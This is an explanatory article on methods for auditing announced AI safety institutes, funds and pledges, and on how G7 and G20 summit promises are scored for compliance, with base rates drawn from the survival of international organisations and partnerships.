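# Auditing what became of announced AI safety initiatives and pledges

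## What an audit of an announced initiative checks

An audit of an announced initiative checks, some months or years after the announcement, whether the people behind it did what they told the public they would do. Political scientists have long checked election manifestos and summit communiqués this way, and journalists do the same with campaign promises. The practice is newer in AI safety. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have steadily announced bodies, funds and pledges, often with no means of follow-up. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the safety pledges the White House gathered from AI companies in 2023.

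The promises come in two sorts. A commitment is a public statement by a government or company that it will do a stated thing, such as test its models before release. An initiative is an announced body or programme. It may be an AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks), a network that links such institutes, a fund that pays for research, or an observatory that collects and publishes information about AI. The main announcements are these:

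- July 2023: the White House voluntary commitments, which more companies joined in September 2023 and July 2024
- July 2023: OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team
- October 2023: the AI Safety Fund
- November 2023: the British and American AI safety institutes
- February 2024: the AI Elections Accord
- February 2024: UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the Seoul summit
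- July 2024: the integrated partnership of the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD
- November 2024: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes
- February 2025: Current AI, a fund launched at the Paris summit
- February 2026: the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

### Staff, money and outputs

For each initiative, an auditor checks whether anyone worked on it, whether the money arrived, and whether it produced anything. Evidence of the inputs, staff and money, includes a named director, a headcount, and a budget line or, better, accounts that show spending. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which guides the scoring of G7 and G20 promises, ranks government actions by depth. Speeches that repeat the promise rank lowest, and allocating money and personnel ranks several steps higher.

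Outputs are the reports, model tests or grants that the staff produce. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) separates them from outcomes, which are the short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs. An auditor can credit the staff with outputs, which they control, but outcomes also depend on other people. If an institute tests a model and publishes a report on a flaw it found, the report is an output. If the developer then fixes the flaw and fewer people are harmed, those are outcomes, but an outsider can rarely tell whether the developer would have fixed it anyway.

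There can be a wide gap between an initiative's outputs and its effect on safety. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, but noted in the same passage that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The partnership was real, but a count of outputs would record little else. An audit that finds staff, money and reports can therefore establish that a body is working, but not whether it has made anyone safer.

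### The steps of an audit

An auditor first establishes the original wording by saving a dated copy of the announcement or finding the earliest archived one, because companies often remove documents from their websites. Later copies are less reliable because they may include edits. For example, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy texts, summarises the commitments of 21 May 2024 from a copy collected on 22 September, so it would not show whether the text had been edited in between.

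Small changes to a pledge's wording can change which models it covers. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. When eight more companies signed that September, the text covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company well behind the leaders could therefore release a new model that the September text covered but the July text did not.

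Next the auditor splits the text into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. The commitment on societal risks became four: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. Such questions can still be hard to answer, and Wang and colleagues call these four exceptionally broad.

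Research on election pledges uses a stricter filter. *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges* (Thomson et al., 2016), which covers 18,743 pledges from 12 countries, counts a statement as a pledge only if someone could gather evidence and argue that the thing did or did not happen. "We support fair treatment for all" fails that test, and "empowering trust and safety teams" probably would too. Even with this filter, when nine coders marked up part of one Canadian manifesto, pairs of coders agreed on average on only 74% of what counted as a pledge. Agreement was 93% when seven coders judged whether governments had fulfilled 40 pledges, though that task was easier in one respect because a country specialist gave every coder the same evidence. Still, two audits of the same promise seem most likely to diverge in how they split the text into pledges.

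Before searching, the auditor sets a deadline and writes down what evidence would count as keeping the promise. Otherwise the standard tends to drift towards whatever the search finds. Wang and colleagues set a cut-off of 31 December 2024, but they refined the criteria for each indicator as they scored and found disagreements. A common cut-off also gives late signers less time. Apple, which signed in July 2024, had about five months, while every other signer had more than fifteen. If a promise has no deadline, the auditor picks a check date and reports how much time the promiser had.

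An auditor should search the same way for every company or body and record the places that yielded nothing. Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents by hand. They then ran one standard query through an AI search tool for every pairing of company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They accepted only what companies had deliberately disclosed, not leaks or press reports. This rule treats companies evenly, but it excludes press reports that may be more accurate. For a government body, the auditor can use more kinds of sources, as Thomson et al. did with legislation, ministerial decrees, budget data and secondary sources.

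When the auditor then codes each initiative, a sensible rule is to rate what happened and leave motives aside. *The Obameter*, PolitiFact's tracker of 533 promises by President Barack Obama, rates a pledge that Congress blocked as broken. PolitiFact's editors chose this rule after realising that they could not judge whether a politician had tried hard enough. Under the same rule, an institute whose legislature refused the money is coded as unfunded, whoever was at fault.

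Auditors also need a rule for coding commitments that don't apply to the organization that made them. Eight of the 16 companies in the White House study made no audio or image models, but Wang and colleagues still credited such companies with meeting the commitment on marking AI-generated content. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an analysis of the AI Elections Accord, has a separate "not applicable" rating. This avoids crediting companies for commitments that don't apply to them, but it can hide a closure. One signatory, True Media, shut down on 14 January, a month before the ratings came out, and received "not applicable" on all eight commitments for the last round of reporting. Its closure would count as a lapse in an audit of whether initiatives survived.

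A second person codes every item without seeing the first person's verdicts. In the White House study, two coders agreed on 363 of 480 verdicts (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. On yes-or-no questions with about as many yeses as noes, two coders would agree half the time by chance, so the scores still depend a good deal on the coders' judgement.

Finally, the auditor dates the result and plans to repeat the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Institutes and pledges change more slowly than models, so repeating the audit yearly with the same indicators is a reasonable minimum.

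### Status labels and lapses

An audit combines its indicators into one overall label. Commitments and bodies need different scales, one for whether the promiser kept the commitment and one for whether the body is still working. A lapse is the first date on which a promiser misses or weakens a commitment, or a body becomes dormant or ends.

| Commitment status | When it applies | Lapse |
|---|---|---|
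| Delivered | Evidence for every indicator by the deadline | No |
| Partly delivered | Evidence for some indicators only | Yes, once the deadline passes |
| Not delivered | The deadline passed and the promised thing did not happen | Yes, on the deadline |
| Weakened | The promiser rewrote the text to demand less, or withdrew it | Yes, on the date of the change |
| Undetermined | Not yet due, or public evidence cannot settle it | No date |

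| Body status | When it applies | Lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Signs of work in the past twelve months | No |
| Dormant | Exists on paper, with no sign of work for twelve months | Yes, on the date of the last sign |
| Absorbed into another body | Another body took it over and continues the work | No, while the work continues |
| Ended | Closed, and nobody continues the work | Yes, on closure |
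| Undetermined | Public evidence cannot settle it | No date |

Twelve months is a short window by the standards of the field. One widely used dataset of international organisations counts a body as dead after ten years without a reported plenary meeting, so an institute founded in 2023 could not be counted as dead before 2033. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, prefers to compare a body's meetings and activities with its own past record, and cautions that a stagnant body has not necessarily failed, because continued meetings can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory. A fixed window is cruder, but an auditor can already apply it to bodies two or three years old, which have hardly any past record to compare with.

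Renamed bodies are the hardest to audit. The British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. A new name alone is not a lapse, so the auditor checks whether the staff, budget and mandate carried over. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) traced 26 major international organisations after their formal end and found that 21 lived on in some form. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and took over parts of twelve. Member states dismantled the remaining five entirely. Existing datasets differ on what became of about one-fifth of terminated organisations. The League of Nations, for instance, is listed as replaced in one and dead in another. Dijkstra and colleagues attribute these differences to definitions that count only formal legal succession, so the scale above tracks whether the work continued.

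A body can also keep its name and office but drop its original purpose. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, allows for organisations that continue with new missions after cooperation in their first field has ended. The two scales then give different results. The body is rated active, but its commitment to do the original job is rated weakened, with a lapse recorded on the date of the change.

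Work done but not published is the other hard case, and the verdict depends on what was promised. If a company promised to publish a safety report and hasn't done so by the deadline, it has not delivered on the commitment, even if the report exists internally. If it promised only to run tests and has published nothing about them, an auditor can't determine whether it delivered. Other auditors are stricter. Those following the summit manual give the lowest score when a full search finds nothing, and they list the sources they searched. That seems fair for governments, whose budgets and laws are mostly public, but for a company's internal security it would treat missing information as failure.

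### A score at one date and a rate over time

A compliance score measures how fully a promiser had carried out a commitment on a given date, under a stated coding rule. A decay rate is the share of still-active initiatives or commitments that lapse in a year. An auditor cannot work out one from the other. A company that meets half its indicators may never have met the other half, or it may have met all of them a year earlier and dropped half since. Only in the second case has compliance decayed, and an auditor needs at least two dated observations, or the date of each lapse, to tell the two cases apart.

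If the same share *h* of the survivors lapses every year, the share *S* still alive after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Solving for *h* gives the constant annual rate:

*h* = 1 − *S*^(1/*t*)

If 12 of 20 institutes are still active after five years, the surviving share *S* is 0.6. The fifth root of 0.6 is about 0.903, so the annual lapse rate *h* is about 9.7%. At that rate, roughly 18, 16, 15, 13 and 12 institutes would remain at the end of each year. Dividing the 40% loss by five gives 8%, which is too low because each year's lapses come out of a shrinking group. The half-life, the time until half have lapsed, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*), or about 6.8 years.

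The result is fragile because there are so few cases. Relabelling one absorbed institute as ended leaves 11 of 20 surviving, raises the rate to 11.3% and shortens the half-life to 5.8 years. Relabelling one ended institute as absorbed changes the figures to 8.3% and 8.0 years. Experts often disagree about what became of a terminated organisation, so a careful auditor would publish the rate under both readings.

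The formula also assumes that every case began at the same time and that the risk of lapse stays constant. Real announcements are spread over three years, and many are censored, meaning they had not lapsed when the audit closed, so their full lifetime is unknown. Survival curves can handle staggered starts and censoring, and they don't assume a constant risk.

### Secrecy and self-description

These checks rely on what outsiders can see, and a lack of public information doesn't show whether a company kept a commitment. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to report publicly, so a zero from Wang and colleagues means that their search didn't find sufficient evidence. The Brennan Center's lowest rating combines "not met" with "no information provided". All of those ratings reflected missing information, with 65.5% going to companies that submitted no report and the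 other 34.5% to reports that skipped a commitment.

Companies can legitimately withhold some details of how they guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because an exact description would help thieves. But the need for secrecy cannot explain all of the silence. At least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three weight-security indicators, and eleven of the 16 companies satisfied none.

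The available evidence often comes from whoever made the pledge. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* contains signatories' own accounts of their progress between February and September 2024. The Brennan Center observed when the accord appeared that it did not require signatories to report and set no benchmarks. Later ratings accepted companies' written claims in good faith without checking them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same problem in the Seoul commitments, where companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results.

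Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with secure access to non-public information, and they say most outside assessments still rely on public material. Until such access is common, an auditor can at least record who supplied each piece of evidence and give more weight to spending accounts, court filings and outside users of an organization's work than to its press releases.

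## How G7 and G20 summit promises are scored

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has scored the promises made at G7 summits every year since 1996. The G7 is a yearly meeting of seven large democracies and the European Union. A sister group scores the G20, which adds emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Politicians know about the scores. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar 2025) reprints a 2015 remark by Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, that the G7's compliance rate was about 80% and that Germany had done pretty well with 87%.

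### From a communiqué to a percentage

The analysts start from the documents that leaders issue at a summit and pull out the commitments, which Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, define as measurable promises of future action towards a target. The Kananaskis summit, which Canada hosted in June 2025, produced 148. The group chose 20 of them as priority commitments. For each one the analysts define the key words and write down what a government must do to earn each score. They then search public documents and media reports for actions dated from the day after the summit until shortly before the next one, and give each member one of three scores:

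- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance, or work still in progress
- −1 for a failure to comply, or for action against the promise

The average over the eight members (the EU counts as one) is the score for that promise, and the average over all the promises is the score for the summit. To turn a score *s* into a percentage, the group adds one and halves the result:

percentage = (*s* + 1) / 2 × 100

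The lowest-scoring promise from Kananaskis, for example, was to develop a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals, the raw materials that batteries and chips need. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives France, Germany and Japan −1 on this promise and the other five members 0. The average is −0.375, which the group rounds to −0.38. Adding one and halving gives 31%. None of the members kept the promise, but a reader could easily take 31% to mean that about a third of them did.

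The conversion raises every figure because a member that has only started work earns half marks. If *p* is the share of verdicts at +1 and *n* the share at −1, the percentage equals (1 + *p* − *n*) / 2. In the Kananaskis table, 106 of the 160 verdicts are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1. Members therefore fully kept 66% of what the analysts checked, but the group reports 80%. For the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, 134 of the 160 verdicts are +1, or 84%, and the group reports 92%. Rapson and Kirton give the long-run share of G7 commitments that members fully met as 62%, while the group usually quotes a long-run average of 78%, and the two figures can both be correct for the same record.

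| Summit | Commitments made | Scored | Interim score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornwall 2021 | 429 | 22 (5%) | 85% | 90% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 653 | 20 (3%) | 91% | 96% |
| Apulia 2024 | 469 | 20 (4%) | 88% | 92% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 148 | 20 (14%) | 75% | 80% |

The interim score covers roughly the first half-year. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) counted actions up to 28 December 2025, and the final report covered actions up to 1 June 2026. By then the EU had scored 95%, Canada 93%, Britain 90%, Germany and Italy 78%, France and the United States 73%, and Japan 65%.

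Each summit's score covers a new list of promises, so the fall from 96% to 80% in two years doesn't show that members stopped keeping older ones. The Kananaskis list included several promises that required something new, such as the minerals roadmap and a shared understanding of transnational repression (governments' harassment of people abroad), on which France, Germany and Italy all scored −1. Nobody rechecked whether members were still keeping their 2023 promises.

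### The 92% for AI promises

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that members have complied with the G7's AI commitments at an average of 92% since 2018, well above the 78% average for all subjects. John Kirton directs the G7 Research Group, and wrote the paper for a lunch discussion that Amazon Web Services helped organise. He concludes from this average that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The average is based on the four commitments that were assessed, out of the 57 that G7 leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024.

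| Summit | What the members promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7 2018 | To promote training and reskilling programmes for new jobs | 75% |
| G7 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practices, and to bring international AI initiatives together | 100% |
| G7 2021 | To aim to rally partners around an open and human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| G7 2023 | To have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process, a forum for discussing generative AI, by the end of the year | 100% |

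None of the four tested a safety result, so a government could earn full marks on all of them without anyone examining an AI model. Kirton's list has no score for two G7 promises more closely related to safety. In 2018 the leaders promised to foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency, according to the official text at the G7 Information Centre. In 2024 they promised closer coordination between their national institutes and offices for AI, which an auditor could have checked by looking for joint tests or publications.

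Five promises scored later leave the average at 92% over nine promises, and still none of the nine concerns the safety of a model. Rudolph and MacKellar scored two from Kirton's list, on AI at work and on digital divides (unequal access to digital technology), at 94% each. The Kananaskis report covers three from the leaders' 2025 statement on AI: digital divides again (94%), support for small firms that adopt AI (88%) and the use of AI in energy systems (88%). By Kirton's count, the number of AI commitments that dealt with risks also fell, from 21 of 24 in 2018 to eight of 47 in the 2025 statement.

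The four scores do not come from one series either. *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal, 2022) scores 22 promises, none of them about AI. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) scores 20 and leaves out the Hiroshima AI process. Kirton's figures for those two years must come from separate assessments. The group seems to go back and score old promises one at a time, because a working note in Kirton's list assigns a 2018 promise to an analyst in January 2025. The choice of promise can change the score considerably. *2018 Charlevoix G7 Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) gives every member full marks on another 2018 promise about workers' skills in a changing economy, while Kirton lists 75% for the reskilling promise.

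The average is lower in a wider sample. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 332 G7 commitments on digital subjects, including AI and quantum technology. The group has assessed 22 of these, for which Scott gives an average of 74%, slightly below the average for all subjects.

### What earns full marks

The scoring rule for the 2019 promise required little of members. *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) split the promise into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share results, exploring ways to share best practices, and supporting international best practices. A member scored +1 for acting on any three, 0 for two, and −1 for one or none. All eight members scored +1.

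For Canada, the analysts first cite the launch of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of experts and officials, by the Canadian and French leaders on 26 August 2019, the last day of the summit and the day before the review period began. They then cite the Canadian government's promise to spend 10 million Canadian dollars over five years on a centre in Montreal. They thus counted a new promise of money as delivery of an older promise to explore. An auditor would have to wait for the centre's accounts to check whether the money arrived.

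The G20's 2023 AI promise was even looser. Leaders meeting in New Delhi said they would work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on how to govern AI internationally. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, asked for one action on cooperation and one on governance discussions, and counted verbal affirmation as an action on cooperation. All 20 members, including China, Russia and the United States, scored +1, for an average of 100%.

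Argentina had been the exception in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), where it scored 0. The evidence for its final +1 includes a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference on digital sovereignty, and a resolution on AI that the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus. Every country in the General Assembly could have claimed the resolution as evidence of its own compliance. The evidence does show that Argentina took part in discussions, but a promise to hold more discussions about a fashionable subject was almost certain to be kept.

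The group set a higher bar for the 2024 promise on AI at work. Rudolph and MacKellar required four strong actions for a +1, such as funding research or setting up retraining programmes. Attending meetings and voicing support were weak actions, which could earn at most a 0. France took too few strong actions and scored 0, and the other seven members scored +1. A speech counts for much less under this rule than under the G20's. The difference between a score of 94% in one row of a table and 100% in another may therefore reflect the rules more than what the governments did, and an average over such rows combines scores given under different rules.

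### What goes with higher compliance

Economists began to score summit promises before the Toronto reports existed. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels took 209 commitments from the economic communiqués of the first fifteen summits, held from 1975 to 1989, keeping only promises concrete enough to quantify. Most of these concerned results such as lower inflation or faster growth, and scores could range from −1 to +1 (Kokotsis and Daniels 1999, *G8 Summits and Compliance*). The two economists reported the average score of 0.317 as 32% and concluded that governments had delivered about a third of what they promised.

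That figure is on a different scale from today's, and the Toronto conversion would turn 0.317 into 66%. Ella Kokotsis later scored 83 commitments that the United States and Canada made between 1988 and 1995 on the environment, debt and aid to Russia. Her overall score of 43% becomes about 72% under the same conversion. So part of the jump from 32% in the early studies to 80% or 90% today comes from the change of scale. Some of the rest is probably because von Furstenberg and Daniels mostly asked whether inflation had fallen, while the Toronto group mostly asks whether a government has acted.

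The early work also tested whether summits had any effect. Von Furstenberg and Daniels compared the promises with OECD forecasts from about the same time, as a measure of what economists expected anyway. They then tested the joint hypothesis that the promises required nothing beyond the forecasts and that summits had no effect. If both were true, the scores would average about zero, with a standard error of 0.07. The 203 scores that Kokotsis and Daniels tabulate average 0.307, more than four standard errors above zero. This rules out chance fairly convincingly, but rejecting a joint hypothesis doesn't show which part was false. The promises may have been ambitious, and governments may have met them partly for other reasons.

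These data give little support to some popular ideas about promises. Promises made by a single country scored 0.306 and joint ones 0.314, so there was no sign that countries shirked when they shared responsibility. Large economies were no more likely than small ones to default on their promises. Promises to adopt a particular policy, which governments control directly, scored slightly below promises about economic results, but there were only ten policy promises, too few to settle the question.

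Kokotsis found a stronger pattern in which ministries were responsible for carrying out the promises. Promises on aid to Russia scored 81% and debt relief 73%, while climate change scored 34% and biodiversity −13% (all on the raw scale, where zero is the midpoint). Treasuries and finance ministries, which handled Russia and debt, had long-established routines for carrying out international agreements, and the G7's finance deputies met regularly to follow up. Environment ministries were younger and had fewer such routines. Officials in Ottawa and Washington gave the same explanation in interviews. The comparison covers two countries and four subjects, so other differences between the subjects could account for some of the gap.

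Rapson and Kirton used 5,994 assessments from the G7 and 7,940 from the G20, each rating one member's compliance with one promise. They fitted regression models to estimate how features of a summit or promise change the probability of compliance.

| Feature | G7, 1975–2021 | G20, 2008–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +30% | +55% |
| Ministers met after the summit | – | +49% |
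| G7 officials' body formed on the same subject | +22% | – |
| Member hosted the summit | +19% | +46% |
| More binding language | – | +37% |
| Promise covers several years | – | −37% |
| Promise names a date | – | −40% |
| Promise names a sum of money | – | −55% |

*A dash means that the article's charts give no estimate for that group.*

The results for meetings and official bodies fit Kokotsis's findings about follow-up, and the Hiroshima AI process had both. Leaders gave the job to ministers in May 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists guiding principles and a code of conduct that October and an OECD pilot of a reporting framework in the summer of 2024. The promise of a discussion process therefore produced documents and a follow-up body within about a year, but finding out whether AI developers follow the code takes a separate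 check.

The results for dates and money conflict with the common advice to make promises specific. The most likely explanation is that analysts can identify a shortfall more easily when a promise includes a date or a sum. A government that promised 5 billion dollars by June and paid 3 billion has clearly failed, but almost any government that promised to strengthen cooperation has done something that qualifies. If this explanation is right, deadlines expose failures more than they cause them, and a forum could raise its compliance score by making its promises vaguer. This would explain some of the high marks for AI promises. Specific promises can still score well. The G7's 2024 promise to make about 50 billion dollars available to Ukraine by the end of the year scored 100% for every member.

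The models also leave most of the variation in compliance unexplained. All the features together accounted for 7.3% of the variance in the G7 and 8.3% in the G20. Some estimates change sign between the two forums. Promises about "international cooperation" were 138% more likely to succeed in the G7 and 40% less likely in the G20. Rapson and Kirton also trained a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the votes of 500 decision trees. It predicted compliance correctly for 88% of the G7 assessments they had held back, and 86% for the G20. A simpler model managed 67%. Since members fully met 62% of G7 commitments, always guessing "met" would be right nearly as often as the simpler model. The random forest's accuracy may be overstated if verdicts on the same promise fell into both the training data and the test data. It was also built to forecast compliance, so it does not show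 a summit's hosts what to change.

### Objections and replies

The choice of commitments is the most obvious weakness. In 2023 the group scored 20 of 653, chosen for their importance, so readers cannot assume that the 96% average holds for the other 633. Rapson and Kirton defend the selection as representing a summit's central priorities and overall achievements. That is a sensible reason to score those promises first, but governments probably gave them the most attention, and the others may have fared worse.

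A second objection is that many of the promises are easy to keep. At Apulia the leaders reiterated their commitment to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, and every member scored +1. But three months after the 2018 summit, when three promises on oceans and coasts averaged 33%, the group's parent programme, the Global Governance Program, wrote that the scores reflected "very strict definitions" and very likely understated what members had done. Strict definitions help when a promise demands something hard, but they can't do much for one that asks governments to continue exploring.

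The group also doesn't test whether a summit caused the actions that it counts. An action must be dated after the summit to count, but governments carry out many plans that they made earlier. For example, Canada and France promoted the Global Partnership on AI during their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019, so it was under way before the leaders made the promise that it helped to fulfil. Von Furstenberg and Daniels's comparison of promises with forecasts comes closest to testing causation, but it covers only economic promises up to 1989. The lack of a causal test matters less for an audit of delivery, where the question is whether the promised thing happened, but it matters a lot for Kirton's conclusion about what leaders' promises achieve.

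Students do much of the coding, and the group relies on volunteers and has no direct funding. Its reports give three different figures for the average interim score of 2023 (93%, 91% and 90%), while the members' individual scores average 91%. These errors are small compared with the gaps between countries, and the group invites corrections and says it will recalibrate scores when new material appears. Its better defence is that its reports are long enough for readers to check the verdicts. The final report on Kananaskis runs to 671 pages and lists dated, footnoted evidence for each one. A reader who thinks a seminar on web accessibility is weak support for Argentina's +1 can look up the evidence and lower the score. Few AI companies' accounts of their own pledges allow this kind of checking.

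### After the first year

The group finishes scoring a summit's promises just before the next summit. That is reasonable for promises with no deadline or one within the year. But in 2024 the G7 also reaffirmed promises to mobilise up to 600 billion dollars for infrastructure by 2027 and to have a fully or mostly decarbonised power sector by 2035. Rudolph and MacKellar scored both at 94% after eleven months, when nobody could yet know whether the members would deliver. The scores reflect steps governments had taken in the right direction, and no later report in the series returns to the promises when they fall due.

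Scores nearly always rise between the interim and the final report because analysts have more months to find qualifying actions. Scores for the 2019 promises rose from 62% to 75% and then 79% over three rounds of checking. Occasionally a score falls, and comparing the two reports reveals a reversal. The American average for the 2024 promises dropped from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, a period that included a change of president. On the 2025 promise about peace in the Middle East, the United States went from +1 in the interim report to −1 in the final one. A reversal in the second year would not be recorded, so the series measures delivery in the first year and can't be used to calculate a decay rate.

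A 2005 aid pledge looked more successful after one year than at its deadline. At Gleneagles in Scotland, the leaders of the G8 (the G7 with Russia) said that they and other donors would raise yearly aid to developing countries by about 50 billion dollars between 2004 and 2010, with half of the increase going to Africa. Aid reached a record of about 107 billion dollars in 2005, but largely because creditors cancelled debts owed by Iraq and Nigeria, and the total fell in real terms in each of the next two years. According to OECD figures for 2010, donors had delivered roughly 30 billion of the extra 50 billion, in 2004 prices, and Africa had received less than half of its 25 billion, so the pledge lapsed partly delivered.

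## What longer follow-ups of bodies and targets found

The G7 scores stop after about a year, but other researchers have followed international organisations and corporate targets for much longer. Their results can serve as base rates for AI initiatives. A base rate is how often something happened in a comparable group, which gives an auditor a starting estimate for a particular case.

### Organisations that exist but do not work

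Gray studied 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. For every year of an organisation's life, Gray coded it as alive, dead or a "zombie". A zombie keeps its office open and keeps meeting but makes little progress towards its goals.

Gray inferred each organisation's status from reference books and trade statistics. Gray coded an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the other years, Gray used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. If the members traded less than the model predicted, Gray coded the organisation as a zombie for that year. If they traded at least as much as predicted and the organisation had met at least once, Gray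 coded it as alive. The organisations were alive in about 52% of the years, zombies in 38% and dead in 10%.

The 38% depends heavily on the trade test. A gravity model's predictions are too high about as often as too low, so many organisations would fall short in any year even if all worked equally well. The test also misses work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States has done little to liberalise trade, but since 1990 it has built what many observers regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Gray's later framework for the United Nations University adds a separate state, "change", which would fit such a case. However, the 2018 coding agreed well with three other sets of ratings of regional economic organisations.

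These shares can't be turned into a decay rate, because they describe years rather than a group of organisations that started together, and because organisations can recover as well as lapse. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, became a zombie in 1994 and counted as alive again in 2013. The share would be 40% if ten organisations each spent four years out of ten as zombies, or if four of the ten became zombies immediately and never recovered, though the risk of lapsing is quite different. To calculate a rate, an auditor would have to divide the number of moves out of "alive" by the years spent alive.

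Gray also found that living organisations tended to have secretariats with more power to make decisions than the rest, and offices in cities where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives staff posted there. The Caribbean Community has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, where the supplement was 25% in 2007, and consultants reported that junior professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs. Hardship pay is a crude measure of how easily an organisation can recruit, since it also reflects crime and poverty that could weaken the organisation in other ways.

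### How often treaty bodies end

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni has studied the simpler question of whether an organisation still exists. States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. The count includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and it excludes those created by other international organisations.

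An organisation counts as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it showed no activity for ten years. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organisations, and 40 merged with another body or joined one. Members dissolved 58, another 48 became inactive, and four reached the end of a fixed term. The cause of the other seven deaths is unexplained. The replacements and mergers, nearly half of the deaths with a known cause, would not count as lapses on the body scale used here if the successor carried on the work.

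Neither the 39% nor the average age at death, 23 years, gives an annual rate, because the organisations started at different times and 343 were still alive. A rate is easier to calculate from the first ten years, since every organisation in the count dates from 2005 or earlier and so had at least ten years in which to fail. Of the 561, 47 failed in their first ten years, which is 8.4%, or 0.9% a year under the constant-rate formula. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a young organisation that went quiet after 2005 had not yet been silent for the ten years the rule requires.

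About half of all the deaths came within twenty years of founding, which implies roughly 64 in the second decade, or at least 1.3% a year of the organisations that had survived the first. The risk of death levels off only after about thirty years.

The rate at which organisations end also varies a great deal by period. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended (3.4% a year), compared with 5% in the 1980s (0.5% a year) and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War (2.0% a year). Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations*, which covers 1815 to 2016, likewise finds that outside shocks are a leading reason why organisations end.

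Of the organisations with worldwide membership, 28% had ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. Technical and scientific bodies were less likely to end than security or economic ones, and several from the nineteenth century, such as the International Telecommunication Union (1865), still operate. When technical bodies did end, a successor usually took over. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones and identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

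### The Johannesburg partnerships

At the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, governments, UN agencies, companies and campaign groups announced voluntary partnerships on subjects such as water and energy. More than 340 eventually registered with the United Nations, which had no strict process for screening them or following up on them.

*Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reports what had become of a sample of these partnerships after more than five years. About 38% had little or no measurable output, and another 86 had produced something not directly related to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 were inactive, had no output or were doing something other than what they had announced. The article gives a sample of 340, but these numbers fit one of about 330, which leaves about 119 partnerships (36%)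 doing what they had said they would do.

The data came from a team at VU University Amsterdam, and Chan's thesis, *Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2014), sets out the coding rule. Coders noted which of eleven functions each partnership claimed, such as training, lobbying or producing knowledge, and which of fifteen kinds of output it had. They then checked whether the outputs fitted the functions. A partnership that promised training, for example, had to have held a workshop, seminar or conference. By June 2008, 37.6% of partnerships had outputs that fully matched their functions, 19.1% had a partial match, and 43.3% had no match.

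The test was lenient, since a single workshop counted towards seven of the eleven functions and the coders did not check whether anyone had learned anything at it. Even so, more than four in ten partnerships failed it completely.

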